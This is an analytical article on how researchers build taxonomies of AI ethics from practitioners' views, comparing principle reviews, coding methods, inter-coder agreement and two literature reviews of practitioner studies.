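# Taxonomies of AI ethics built from practitioners' views: how they are made and what they leave out

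## What these taxonomies are and how categories are formed

A taxonomy of AI ethics built from practitioners' views is an ordered set of categories into which researchers sort what practitioners think and do about ethics. Practitioners are people who build or deploy AI systems, but studies differ in whom they include. Some cover only engineers and data scientists, while others add managers, designers or the workers who label training data. The source material may be interviews, survey answers, published studies, or files that developers write in the course of their work. In each case, researchers read a large number of remarks, decide which belong together, and name the groups.

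Most of these studies base their idea of ethics on AI ethics principles, which are short, general norms such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Governments, companies and associations had written dozens of lists of such principles before researchers began to seriously study what practitioners thought of them.

### From lists of principles to the people expected to apply them

Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the first reviews of sets of AI ethics principles, recalls that in early 2018 a new set seemed to appear "every other day". In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld says the same vocabulary kept recurring, but there was no way to tell how similar the documents really were. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) supports Fjeld's recollection of how quickly they appeared. It collected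 200 guidelines from 37 countries and dated 129 of them to 2017 to 2019, including 61 to 2018 alone.

Most later work cites an older and smaller review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They searched until April 2019 and found 84 documents, 88% of them issued after 2016. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 labels, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these labels into thirteen categories and merged two of them into related categories. None of the eleven remaining principles appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in six.

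Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reviewed 36 documents and arrived at eight themes, one of which, fairness and non-discrimination, appeared in every document. Corrêa and colleagues arrived at seventeen themes.

The number of AI ethics principles is eight, eleven or seventeen, depending on the review. Some of the difference comes from which documents were sampled, but a good deal comes from how the reviewers grouped principles. Jobin and colleagues put safety and security under non-maleficence and kept trust as its own category. Fjeld and colleagues made safety and security a theme, while Corrêa and colleagues grouped safety, security, reliability and trustworthiness together. Corrêa and colleagues also published their rule for adding a separate principle. Documents had to cite it more than ten times, and it could not fit into another category unless the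 coders rewrote that category's description. Under that rule, children's rights, labour rights and truthfulness each became a principle. A higher threshold would presumably have produced a shorter list from the same 200 documents.

The same category name can also cover opposed positions. Corrêa and colleagues repeat a comparison from Fjeld's review between a Chinese white paper on AI standards and an Indian strategy paper. The Chinese paper treated collecting personal information beyond what people had consented to as compatible with privacy, while the Indian paper called for the public to be informed well enough to give real consent. A count of documents that mention privacy would include both. Jobin and colleagues found the same problem with transparency, where documents disagreed on what developers should disclose: source code, data use, known limitations, or even investments.

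The lists had another weakness, which pushed researchers towards practitioners. Few documents spoke to the people who would have to act on them. Of the 84, Jobin and colleagues found 24 that addressed the issuer's own staff or members and only three that addressed developers or designers elsewhere. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools for implementing principles in about 2% of their 200. Jobin and colleagues closed by calling for a move from formulating principles to translating them into practice. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in AI through the Practitioner’s View*, took the next step in the argument: whatever the guidelines and company policies may contain, their implementation is in the end up to practitioners, so someone should find out what practitioners think. (How wide the gap between principles and practice really is, and what causes it, remains in dispute.)

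### Australia's eight principles

Several later studies use the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) as their framework. The document lists eight voluntary principles. The right-hand column below gives the closest of Jobin and colleagues' eleven categories for each principle, though some matches are loose.

| Principle | What it asks | Nearest of the eleven categories |
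|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment | Beneficence; sustainability |
| Human-centred values | They should respect human rights, diversity and the autonomy of individuals | Dignity; freedom and autonomy (but diversity falls under justice) |
| Fairness | They should be inclusive and accessible and should not discriminate unfairly | Justice and fairness |
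| Privacy protection and security | They should uphold privacy rights and data protection and keep data secure | Privacy (but security falls under non-maleficence) |
| Reliability and safety | They should operate reliably in line with their intended purpose | Non-maleficence |
| Transparency and explainability | People should be able to tell when AI significantly affects them and when they are dealing with it | Transparency |
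| Contestability | People whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or outcomes | Justice and fairness |
| Accountability | The people responsible for each phase should be identifiable and answerable, with human oversight possible | Responsibility |

The contestability row shows how the choice of categories changes the counts. The 2019 review includes appeal and redress under justice, so a coder using its categories would count an engineer's remark about an appeals form as a remark about fairness. A coder using the Australian list would count the same remark under contestability, and the fairness count would be one lower.

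Researchers have given practical reasons for choosing this list. Pant and colleagues adopted its definitions because no universal set exists and because it covers a wide range, including less common entries such as contestability. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that developers write for AI coding agents. Its researchers add that the government refined the list through public consultation, that the list applies to any AI system whatever its legal risk class, and that it defines each principle in a single short statement, which they could paste straight into a prompt. These are good reasons for picking a workable list, but they don't show that ethics divides into these eight parts, and none of these studies argues that it does.

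The list's official standing has changed since most of the studies that rely on it appeared. On 21 October 2025 the Australian Government published new guidance for industry, based on six practices, and it now describes the eight principles largely in the past tense. The principles are still current inside the public service. The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* is based on them, and the APS Academy's *AI Ethics Principles*, a training resource for all Australian public servants, listed all eight in July 2026.

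### Two products under one name

Researchers use "taxonomy of AI ethics" for two quite different things. A taxonomy of principles sorts concerns by the value at stake, such as fairness or privacy. A taxonomy of practitioners' relation to ethics sorts remarks by whether they concern what practitioners know, believe, need, find hard or do about ethics. Pant and colleagues' five categories (awareness, perception, need, challenge and approach) are of the second type, although they took their definitions of the principles from the Australian list.

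If a data scientist says, "I only found out last month that we have a policy on bias," the remark belongs under fairness in a taxonomy of principles and under awareness in a taxonomy of practitioners' relation to ethics. Both placements are correct, but neither can replace the other. A company that uses only the first taxonomy may learn that fairness came up in half its interviews, but not whether its staff lack information, lack time or disagree with the policy. With only the second, it may learn that half its staff complained of obstacles without learning which of its commitments are in danger.

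The confusion matters most when someone compares studies. If one team reports that transparency is the leading concern and another reports that it is lack of time, both findings can be true.

### From a remark to a category

Analysts of interviews usually work through three levels of grouping. A code is a short label on a passage, a concept is a group of similar codes, and a category is a group of similar concepts. Take an invented remark by an engineer:

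"We compare error rates across age groups before each release. Last time the error rates for older users were high, but the release date was fixed, so we shipped, and nobody wrote down who had decided to."

In inductive coding, the analyst forms categories from the material rather than from a list fixed beforehand. The analyst might give this passage three codes: "compares errors by group", "release date fixed" and "decision left no record". Engineers in other interviews have said that a client wanted the demonstration early and that no one had budgeted hours for checks. The analyst groups the codes for these statements with "release date fixed" under the concept "time pressure". Later, the analyst sees that "time pressure" resembles other concepts, such as "missing tools" and "unclear authority", and gathers them into a category called "challenge".

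In deductive coding, by contrast, the analyst chooses the categories first. Using the eight Australian principles, the analyst checks which definition each part of the remark fits. Worse error rates for older users fall under fairness. The missing record falls under accountability, since the people responsible should be identifiable. The fixed release date doesn't fit any of the eight principles.

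| Level | Inductive coding | Deductive coding with the eight principles |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | "the date was fixed, so we shipped" | "the numbers for older users were poor" |
| Code | Release date fixed | Unequal error rates by age |
| Concept | Time pressure | Unequal performance across groups |
| Category | Challenge (formed last) | Fairness (chosen first) |
| What drops out of the result | That older users got the worse product | That a deadline settled the matter |

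Although both analysts were careful, the inductive result will make a manager think about schedules, and the deductive result about bias testing, which this team was already doing.

Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) used deductive coding in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. Between February and April 2021 they interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and matched each concept in the transcripts to the most relevant of the eight principles. Participants received a summary of the principles before the interviews, and the interviewers began by drawing out the three or four most pertinent to each person's work. Having seen the principles in advance, participants were more likely to say things that fit them, although the interviewers partly guarded against this by also asking about ethical factors that the list omits.

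A fixed list has the advantage of showing analysts which topics interviewees rarely mention. Human-centred values came up in three of the 21 interviews. Analysts who had started without a list might never have created that category, and so could not have reported how little people said about it.

Inductive coding is never entirely free of prior ideas either. Jobin and colleagues labelled their passages inductively, but they drew on the normative ethics literature to group the labels. As a result, non-maleficence, a term from medical ethics, became the name of a category that includes cybersecurity.

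Many researchers now combine the two procedures. Gao and colleagues fixed the eight principles as the top level and let codes form freely underneath. They ended with 125 codes in 30 categories, with three or four categories for each principle. The team drew a separate sample of 68 to 95 files for every principle, common or rare, so each was bound to yield some codes. The even spread therefore doesn't show that developers care about all eight equally.

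### How to test a taxonomy

The method literature on taxonomies comes mostly from information systems research and software engineering, and it is stricter than the usual practice in AI ethics. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. In their notation:

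T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Here T is the taxonomy, Dᵢ is one of its n dimensions, and the Cᵢⱼ are the characteristics within that dimension. Each object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics within a dimension must not overlap and must together cover every object.

Under this definition, the two products described above could be two dimensions of a single taxonomy, with each remark assigned one principle and one relation to ethics. The engineer's remark shows why that is hard in practice. It fails the test of overlap because it concerns both fairness and accountability, and it fails the test of coverage because its middle clause fits no principle. An analyst can split the remark into pieces that each fit one category, add a category for what is left over, or give up the strict definition and allow several labels per passage.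 Gao and colleagues chose the last option, which is sensible for prose but means that the principles' shares no longer add up to 100%.

Categories also need clear definitions, even when they seem distinct from one another. Gao and colleagues had language models assign principles to sections of text, using a prompt that already included some examples of borderline cases. By human judgement, 96% of the assignments to accountability were correct, compared with 25% for human-centred values. The second figure rose to 71% after the researchers added more examples of the boundaries between principles. The one-sentence definition had not made clear what to exclude, which may cause problems for human coders too.

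The analyst also needs a rule for when to stop. In the method Nickerson and colleagues describe, the researcher forms or revises the categories, either from cases or from theory, then checks a set of ending conditions and repeats the process if any fails. The mechanical conditions include having examined all the objects or a representative sample, and having completed a last round that did not add, merge or split any categories. Other conditions require judgement, such as whether the taxonomy is concise enough to use and detailed enough to tell objects apart. Interview researchers have a looser equivalent called saturation. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, kept recruiting until they judged that new participants were bringing no new perspectives.

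One of Nickerson and colleagues' mechanical conditions is that every characteristic must have at least one object, so the researcher should remove a category that stays empty. This works well for mobile phone applications, their worked example, but suits the study of ethics badly. If a government asks for contestability and no developer mentions it, the empty category is perhaps the most interesting finding in the study.

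The last consideration is whether a taxonomy is useful, and to whom. Nickerson and colleagues ask researchers to begin with a "meta-characteristic", the one broad feature from which all the categories should follow, and to derive it from the taxonomy's purpose and expected users. In their example, a classification of computers for buyers who want processing power would differ from one for buyers who care about how they will use the machine. They say they cannot specify in advance what makes a taxonomy useful. It should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory, but the only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use it, which they admit is circular.

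Published taxonomies often fall short of these standards. Nickerson and colleagues classed 24 of the 73 papers they surveyed as intuitive, meaning that the researchers had proposed whatever groups made sense to them. In *Taxonomies in software engineering*, Usman, Britto and colleagues (2017) examined 270 studies and found that the classification procedure lacked sufficient detail in 86.53% of cases. The most common form of validation, at 45.76%, was illustration, in which researchers showed that some examples fit. Few taxonomies had ever been extended or revised. Four years later, in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) still found that researchers applied the 2013 method inconsistently and without enough transparency. All three surveys predate most taxonomies of practitioners' views on AI ethics and cover other subjects, but they suggest first checking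 whether a stranger could use a new taxonomy's written procedure to sort fresh remarks.

### How far two coders agree

The usual evidence that a stranger could do so is a figure called Cohen's kappa. It measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

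Suppose two coders sort 100 remarks into "ethical", meaning that the remark concerns ethics, and "not".

| | Second coder: ethical | Second coder: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: ethical | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First coder: not | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 40 + 45 = 85 of the 100 remarks, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but kept the same totals. Both would say "ethical" with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, and both would say "not" with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

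The correction matters more when one label is rare. If the coders still disagree on 15 remarks but agree on "ethical" for only 5 and on "not" for 80, observed agreement is still 0.85. Chance agreement rises to 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78, because two people who label most remarks "not" will often agree by chance, and kappa drops to about 0.32.

The work of Gao and colleagues shows that this matters in practice. Two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.81 on whether a file concerned ethics at all, and 0.72 on whether a section reflected the principle assigned to it. When the team compared the language models' labels with human ones on the 962 files held back for testing, kappa was 0.73. But those files came from a sample drawn in roughly equal parts from files flagged by both models, by one and by neither. In the full collection, the unflagged files outnumber the others by more than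 six to one. When the researchers weighted the result to match the collection, kappa fell to 0.39, because relevant files that the models had missed counted for far more. A prompt with examples of borderline cases raised the weighted figure to 0.80. A kappa in a study of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what mix of material it describes.

Even a very high kappa does not show that the categories are the right ones. Two coders who have both learned to put every mention of "bias" under fairness will agree perfectly, but both will misfile an engineer's comment about the bias term in a neural network, which is a number added to a calculation. Agreement shows that people can apply a definition in the same way, but a second coder cannot settle whether that definition picks out ethics. Gao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that some of the instructions they counted under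 a principle may reflect ordinary good engineering, with no ethical motive.

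## Taxonomies built from published studies

By the early 2020s, researchers had interviewed and surveyed enough practitioners that others could build a taxonomy from the published studies alone. In a grounded theory literature review, reviewers code the findings of those studies inductively and use the emerging categories to guide their search for more studies. Pant and colleagues used this method to develop their five categories. A first version of their review appeared in 2022, and the 2024 journal version includes searches up to the end of 2022.

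*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners in companies. Its reference list includes 18 of the 38 studies that Pant and colleagues used, some in a later version. Yet the two reviews' categories have little in common, mostly because the teams asked different questions, searched in different places and ended their searches nearly three years apart.

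### The search for 38 studies

The more common method is a systematic review, in which reviewers fix their search and criteria beforehand and try to find every relevant paper. Pant and colleagues decided against it because few papers were mainly about practitioners' views of ethics. Relevant remarks were often in papers on other subjects and could not be identified from the title or abstract.

They searched four databases: the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, SpringerLink and Wiley Online Library. They tried six search strings before settling on one. A paper counted as a hit if it matched at least one term from each row of the table. The asterisk stands for any ending.

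| Part of the string | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ethics, trust, morals, fairness, responsib* | ethic*, moral*, fairness |
| Technology | artificial intelligence, AI, machine learning | the same three, plus data science |
| People | software developer, software practitioner, data scientist, machine learning, software engineer, programmer | software developer, software practitioner, programmer |

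The team dropped the search term "data scientist" because it brought in more papers than they could read. They acknowledge that they may have missed relevant studies as a result, which seems likely, since data scientists build many AI systems. They don't discuss dropping "software engineer" or "responsib*". Companies usually call this work responsible AI, so the search would have missed a paper that used only that name and never mentioned ethics, morals or fairness.

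Neither version of the search string included "explainability" or "interpretability", which the team also lists as a limitation. They had added "fairness" because "ethics" alone returned nothing in two of the databases. Fairness was the only principle the string named, so studies of fairness were more likely to be included than studies of transparency.

Without a date limit, the final search string returned 9,899 papers. Restricting it to January 2010 to September 2022 left 1,337, or 1,073 without duplicates. Pant and colleagues then screened 683: the first 200 from each of the three larger databases and all 83 from Wiley. Titles and abstracts were a poor guide to relevance, so they scanned full texts and found only 13 relevant papers. At the same rate of about 2%, the several hundred unscreened hits would have contained roughly seven more, or fewer if the databases had listed the best matches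 first.

Snowballing worked better, adding 25 studies for a total of 38. The team checked the reference lists of the 13 papers and the later papers that cited them, and relaxed the rules to admit papers from any database, student theses, reports and preprints. The team writes that, in hindsight, it should have started from papers it already knew.

Snowballing has its own bias, because researchers tend to cite people in their own field. If sociologists had studied AI engineers without citing any of the 13 papers or being cited by them, the review would have missed their work. Pant and colleagues concede that they may have missed work in the social sciences and humanities, although they attribute this to the search terms. The sample is also concentrated by author. Ville Vakkuri is the first author of five of the 38 studies, including three of the four that the review cites for the claim that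 developers know ethics is important.

### From findings sections to categories

The researchers began with the 13 papers from the database search. They coded every line of each findings section, which contained both the original researchers' conclusions and the quotations those researchers had chosen to print. Some papers produced hundreds of codes and others only a few. The team gave each code a number and the label of its study so they could trace it back. They compared new codes with existing ones as they built concepts and categories.

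They also wrote memos, short notes on patterns the analyst notices while coding. The example they print is about the gap between principles and practice. The memos helped them see how concepts were related and which ideas to pursue in further papers.

The first author did the coding, the second reviewed the codes and concepts, and the other two questioned the results in meetings. They published no kappa or other measure of agreement. Many qualitative researchers would not expect one because they consider discussion among analysts a better check. Without such a measure, however, there is no evidence that a second coder working alone would have sorted the same passages the same way.

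All five categories came from these 13 papers. For the other 25, the team switched to targeted coding, in which the analyst codes only passages that seem relevant to the existing categories. They coded two or three sentences or a short paragraph at a time, and the work went much faster. They could still add concepts, but they placed them under the existing categories. The team therefore coded about two thirds of the studies in a way that is closer to deductive coding than the name "grounded theory" suggests.

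This may have caused at least one significant omission. Pant and colleagues say they were surprised to find no information on the tools practitioners use to implement ethics, apart from one study that mentioned tools without details. But one of their 38 studies, by Wesley Deng and colleagues (2022), is titled *Exploring how machine learning practitioners (try to) use fairness toolkits*. They quote two remarks from it, one about time pressure and one about consulting the people who built a data set. The study was a preprint, which the original rules excluded, so it was probably added by snowballing. By then the coder was looking for awareness, perception, need, challenge and approach. Tools could have gone under approach, but the team says nobody was specifically looking for them.

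Finally, Pant and colleagues decided what kind of result their material supported. Grounded theory researchers have standard templates for presenting results, including a process, a set of strategies and a taxonomy. Pant and colleagues chose a taxonomy because it fitted their data best and the method lets researchers choose the form of presentation. A taxonomy only has to identify the main aspects and organize the material, whereas a theory would have had to explain how the categories affect one another, for example whether developers who know more about ethics act differently when a deadline approaches.

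That was a sensible choice, since many of their concepts depend on a few remarks by individual participants. But they don't always keep to it. In their discussion they write that the implementation of ethics depends on how practitioners perceive it, which is a causal claim that a sorted collection of remarks cannot establish.

### Five categories and six groups of concepts

Awareness covers what practitioners know about, including their own limitations. Perception covers their opinions. Need covers what they lack, challenge covers what gets in their way, and approach covers what they do or think should be done. Pant and colleagues arranged concepts about principles, the team, the organisation, users, data and the AI system under these five categories. The cells below give an example of each combination they found, and a dash means they reported none.

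| Category | Principles | Team | Organisation | Users | Data | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing that transparency is a goal | Knowing one's own role and biases | – | – | – | – |
| Perception | Ethics is essential, or secondary | – | – | Users don't care until something goes wrong | Careful handling prevents harm | Every system has some bias |
| Need | A shared definition of ethics | Better communication | – | – | – | – |
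| Challenge | Turning principles into practice | – | Small budgets and short deadlines | – | Little control over data collection | Unpredictable behaviour |
| Approach | Combining ethical and legal checks | Discussing hypothetical cases | Audits and ethics boards | – | – | – |

Only the column for principles is full. Most of the original researchers were studying ethics or fairness and asked practitioners about it, so we would expect this column to be full whatever practitioners think about outside interviews. It is therefore weak evidence for the team's interpretation that practitioners are most concerned about principles.

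The approach row needs care too, because it combines things practitioners had done with things they only proposed. Practitioners had documented decisions so that someone could trace them later, for example, while testing job applicants with a quiz about fairness was one participant's suggestion. Pant and colleagues distinguish the two in their text but not in the category, so anyone who uses the category as a list of current practice will overestimate how much companies do.

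Users appear only under perception, and practitioners' comments about them are mostly unflattering. Participants described users as uninterested in how a system works, unable to understand it, or likely to lose faith in a model that leaves out their favourite indicator. Some thought users shared responsibility for the outcomes. Pant and colleagues use "users" for both the clients who commission a system and the people who use it, although they try to say which group each study meant. They conclude that practitioners are less concerned with users, and that there were no reported needs or challenges related to users in the literature.

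The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the coders put some of the material on users in other columns. One participant found it hard to make a system transparent to customers, which they filed under challenges related to principles. Another wanted to involve people with lived experience of harm to gender non-binary users, which they filed under needs related to the team. They filed trouble collecting good data because people did not engage enough with the product under challenges related to data. All three could have gone in the column for users. That column looks emptier than it should because the coders usually filed a remark by the principle, team or data it mentioned, even when it was also about the people affected.

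### Where the sorting breaks down

One participant in a 2019 study by Vakkuri and colleagues said they "try to use the word 'ethics' as little as possible" because everyone understands it differently. Pant and colleagues quote this remark twice, under "need" to support the case for a universal definition of ethics, and under "challenge" to show that practitioners find the concept hard to discuss. They could also have put it under "approach", since the speaker avoids the word to get a point across.

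The taxonomy also splits the gap between principles and practice across three categories. It counts mentions of the gap as awareness, requests for tools to close it as a need, and difficulty translating principles into practice as a challenge, though these often come from the same people describing one experience.

Because of this overlap, the five categories do not meet Nickerson and colleagues' strict definition of a single dimension. Pant and colleagues partly address this by calling their taxonomy "multi-faceted", since one remark can have several facets. The overlap does little harm when the categories serve as headings for a discussion, but it becomes a problem when someone counts the comments in each category. A company that sorted its staff's comments this way could report the same twenty complaints as twenty needs and twenty challenges.

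The review by Pant and colleagues also covers a wider group of practitioners than its stated scope. In the journal version, they say they focused on people in technical development and not on managers, and they list this as a limitation. Yet two of the 38 studies have a management perspective in their titles: *Management perspective of ethics in artificial intelligence* (2021), by Baker-Brunnbauer, and a 2020 paper on AI services in companies by Frick and colleagues, subtitled *A managerial perspective*. The review cites the first to support the need for a universal definition and the second to support the view that AI systems will always have biases. A third study, by Chivukula and colleagues (2020), is about the practice of user-experience designers, though the review labels its quotations "AI practitioner". Including these people may well have improved the review, but a reader who takes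 the stated scope literally will attribute some managers' and designers' views to engineers.

Some of the review's summaries do not match its findings. The section on awareness opens by saying that most articles reported developers who were aware of ethics, but it cites six of the 38. The section's closing summary says that few practitioners reported such awareness. The review gives no numbers that would reconcile the first claim, which is about articles, with the second, which is about people.

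Pant and colleagues also attribute two remarks inconsistently. In the findings, they credit a 2021 study by Kelley with the remarks that ethics is a "non-functional requirement" and that it cannot be outsourced. In the discussion, they credit both to a 2020 survey by Vakkuri and colleagues. The journal version did not resolve the conflict. Both opinions are plausible and neither is unusual, so the error does not invalidate the taxonomy. However, each code was labelled so that readers could trace a remark to its setting, and for these two remarks the paper names different studies in different sections.

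### What the authors' defence covers

Pant and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they missed studies. They argue that a grounded theory literature review aims to capture the "lay of the land" by identifying key aspects of a topic and explaining them in depth, rather than to be complete. The team chose studies that could add to the emerging categories rather than trying to assemble a representative sample. They say others could repeat the process but could not easily reproduce the results.

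This is a fair defence of the categories in the taxonomy. If several studies describe managers who push for earlier release, then pressure from managers belongs there, and reading another fifty papers would not change that. The defence is much weaker for what is absent. Reviewers can say that the literature reported no challenges related to users, or that information on tools is lacking, only if they searched nearly all of the literature or at least looked for those things in the papers they had. Empty cells in this taxonomy are therefore best treated as topics for the next study to investigate.

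The defence doesn't help with overlapping categories or conflicting labels, which don't depend on how many papers the team read. It also doesn't help a reader judge how common a view is. Pant and colleagues mostly write "some participants" or "a participant", and a view held by one person can become a concept alongside views that dozens shared. When they compare methods, they list assessing the quality of studies as a step in a systematic review but not in their own method. They caution readers about one study with only six participants, but it appears throughout the findings.

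### A review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues aimed for the widest possible coverage and looked for peer-reviewed research involving industry practitioners, published from 2018 to August 2025. The earliest papers they found were from 2019. They excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers, academics, crowdworkers or end users, as well as papers that presented a tool without studying people.

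They started with 45 papers they already knew, as Pant and colleagues wished they had done. They then ran keyword searches in four computer science databases and targeted searches in four others, including PubMed and Web of Science. Where those returned too many results, they read the first 300 for each query and separately searched the journals that had published the relevant papers. Finally, they followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new.

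The search string in their appendix requires a word for the workplace, such as "industry" or "company", a word for an empirical method, such as "interview", and a topic, such as "responsible AI", "fairness", "harm" or "bias". Unlike the older search, it does not name any occupations. "Explainability" is missing from this string too, although the review has a whole section on it. The studies in that section presumably came from papers the team already knew, from citations, or from variants of the string in other databases.

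Two researchers annotated each paper's methods, results and recommendations, and grouped the annotations into provisional themes. Each of the other researchers then read five papers and tried to fit their own notes into those themes, or proposed new ones. After a joint discussion, the first two read the remaining papers to fill out the themes. The team did all the reading without generative AI.

The result is four areas of progress, each paired with a challenge that persists and with proposals for dealing with it.

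| Progress | Persistent challenge | What researchers propose |
|---|---|---|
| More practitioners know that responsible AI exists and matters | They lack the knowledge and training to carry it out | Teaching in degree courses and on the job |
| Dedicated roles and routines are replacing individual advocates | Companies provide too few people, too little time and too little money | Reducing the effort required; appealing to profit, customer demand and regulation |
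| Companies are adopting policies, guidelines and toolkits | Most of these don't fit the particular application, field or stage of development | Designing them together with practitioners |
| Teams are starting to consult end users, outside experts and data annotators | Cost, confidentiality and missing channels limit what outsiders can contribute | Permanent programmes and review boards |

Deng and colleagues separate awareness from knowledge and attitude, which the older taxonomy does not do. Awareness means recognising that an issue exists and matters to the organisation, knowledge means having the skills to deal with it, and attitude means how much people value it against speed or accuracy. The researchers find that awareness has risen while knowledge lags. In the 2022 study of fairness toolkits, for instance, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the sex column from their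 data, which often fails because other columns can stand in for it. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant. All of these people were aware of fairness, so their cases would have seemed encouraging under the older taxonomy's first category.

For the second pair, the reviewers follow three tasks: testing for fairness, making models explainable, and writing documentation. In the earlier studies, developers discovered biases by chance or looked into them after a public incident. Studies since 2023 more often describe established procedures, and in some companies good documentation now counts towards a person's performance review. Staffing and budgets have not kept up, and participants describe teams that must work to product developers' schedules and have time only for superficial checks.

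The third pair is about fit. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners increasingly use and adapt toolkits, but that most tools examine a model's outputs and few help with earlier decisions, such as how to define the problem or label the data. Many papers call for more specific tools, but only 19 of the 161 propose one for a particular application, field or stage.

The fourth pair is the first to treat users separately. Since 2023, studies have described companies that ask users to help test systems or that use their complaints in audits. Most of this contact goes through user-experience researchers and happens after the main features are finished. Experts are expensive and busy, and annotators often have no way to object to instructions they think are biased.

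The reviewers count how many papers mention some of these challenges. More than 120 mention insufficient expertise or training, more than 120 mention that companies give the work low priority, and more than 100 mention tools and guidelines that are too abstract. These counts are more precise than "some participants", but they don't show what share of practitioners has each problem, and there is no matching count of papers that found the opposite. The wording also overstates the numbers in places. Deng and colleagues say nearly all papers mention the lack of organisational support, but 120 of 161 is about three quarters.

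### What 161 studies did to find out

The newer review's count of methods is perhaps its most useful part for anyone judging this field. Deng and colleagues found interviews in 106 of the 161 studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments. The counts overlap, since 18 of the workshop studies also included interviews. The review includes some ethnographies, which involve long observation on site, but gives no separate figure for them.

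The interview studies had 27 participants on average, the workshop studies 12 and the surveys 201. These details call for some caution because the reviewers give the interview studies a standard deviation of 25.79 and a range of 12 to 55 participants. Values in that range cannot have a standard deviation much above 21.5, half the distance between the two ends. The reviewers' figures on participants' countries also differ between sections. These inconsistencies do not affect the main point that most of what researchers know about practitioners is what practitioners have told them.

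This limits both reviews in the same way. If an engineer tells an interviewer that the team tests for fairness before every release, the statement can pass from a study's findings section into a review's "approach" category or "professionalised practices" theme without anyone checking whether the tests took place.

### Why the categories differ

The research questions explain much of the difference between the two taxonomies. Pant and colleagues asked what the literature says about practitioners' "views and experiences", and their categories cover what a practitioner knows, thinks, needs, struggles with and does. Deng and colleagues asked about current practices and challenges, and how others might better support the work. Their themes cover how an organisation trains people, creates roles, adopts tools and talks to outsiders, and each theme ends with recommendations.

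The 2022 toolkit study shows what this does to a single source. Both teams read it. For the older review, it yielded remarks about deadlines and about consulting the builders of data sets. For the newer one, it is evidence of how practitioners misunderstand fairness measures. Neither reading is wrong, but someone who knew only the first would never guess that the study was about toolkits. (The first author of the toolkit study also led the 2026 review, which must have helped.)

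The choice of sources also affected the results. The older review includes theses and research on the public sector, and it leans towards software engineering. The newer one covers only industry, draws heavily on research into human-computer interaction, and includes many studies of designers and product managers, so communication problems between technical and non-technical staff are far more prominent in it. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met the review's criteria for inclusion. They therefore know the field well, but they chose the starting papers partly from their own work, and some of them are assessing practices in an industry that employs them.

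Deng and colleagues also had later studies to draw on. By their yearly figures, 107 of the 161 studies appeared in 2023 or later, after Pant and colleagues' search had ended, and most of the evidence for progress comes from these. Pant and colleagues could hardly have found a theme of established roles and routines in studies that mostly described improvisation. It is hard to tell from a review how far the later studies show real change and how far they reflect different companies and questions. Even the newer review is mostly about systems that make predictions or classifications. Deng and colleagues say that research on practitioners who work with generative AI was still scarce when they stopped collecting studies in August 2025.

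Every theme begins with an improvement and then describes what is still wrong. This paired structure presents a large literature clearly, but it has no natural place for something that got worse. Deng and colleagues report that generative AI has widened the gaps in knowledge by making "fair output" harder to define, but they mention this decline within the theme on training, where it is easy to miss. A table with a column for declines might have made it a separate finding.

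Deng and colleagues do not cite the older review by Pant and colleagues. Their list of comparable literature reviews includes a different paper by Pant and colleagues, a survey of practitioners, so they may have confused the two.

### Coding other people's findings

A reviewer who codes the findings sections of published studies is at least two steps away from the practitioners. The original researchers chose the questions, decided which answers formed a theme, and published a few quotations. The reviewer sees only that selection. If engineers talked mostly about unrelated subjects and only briefly about bias, the published findings would still be about bias.

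The questions researchers ask can even determine the categories. The titles of the 38 studies include "What do industry practitioners need?", "Mapping the challenges", "Employee perceptions" and "ethical awareness". Need, challenge, perception and awareness are four of the five categories that Pant and colleagues say emerged from the data. They were in the data because the original researchers had asked about them. The newer review, by Deng and colleagues, has a similar problem at the search stage. Its published search string accepts only papers whose abstracts contain "practices", "perceptions", "needs" or "challenges", which helps explain why the results are organised by practices and challenges.

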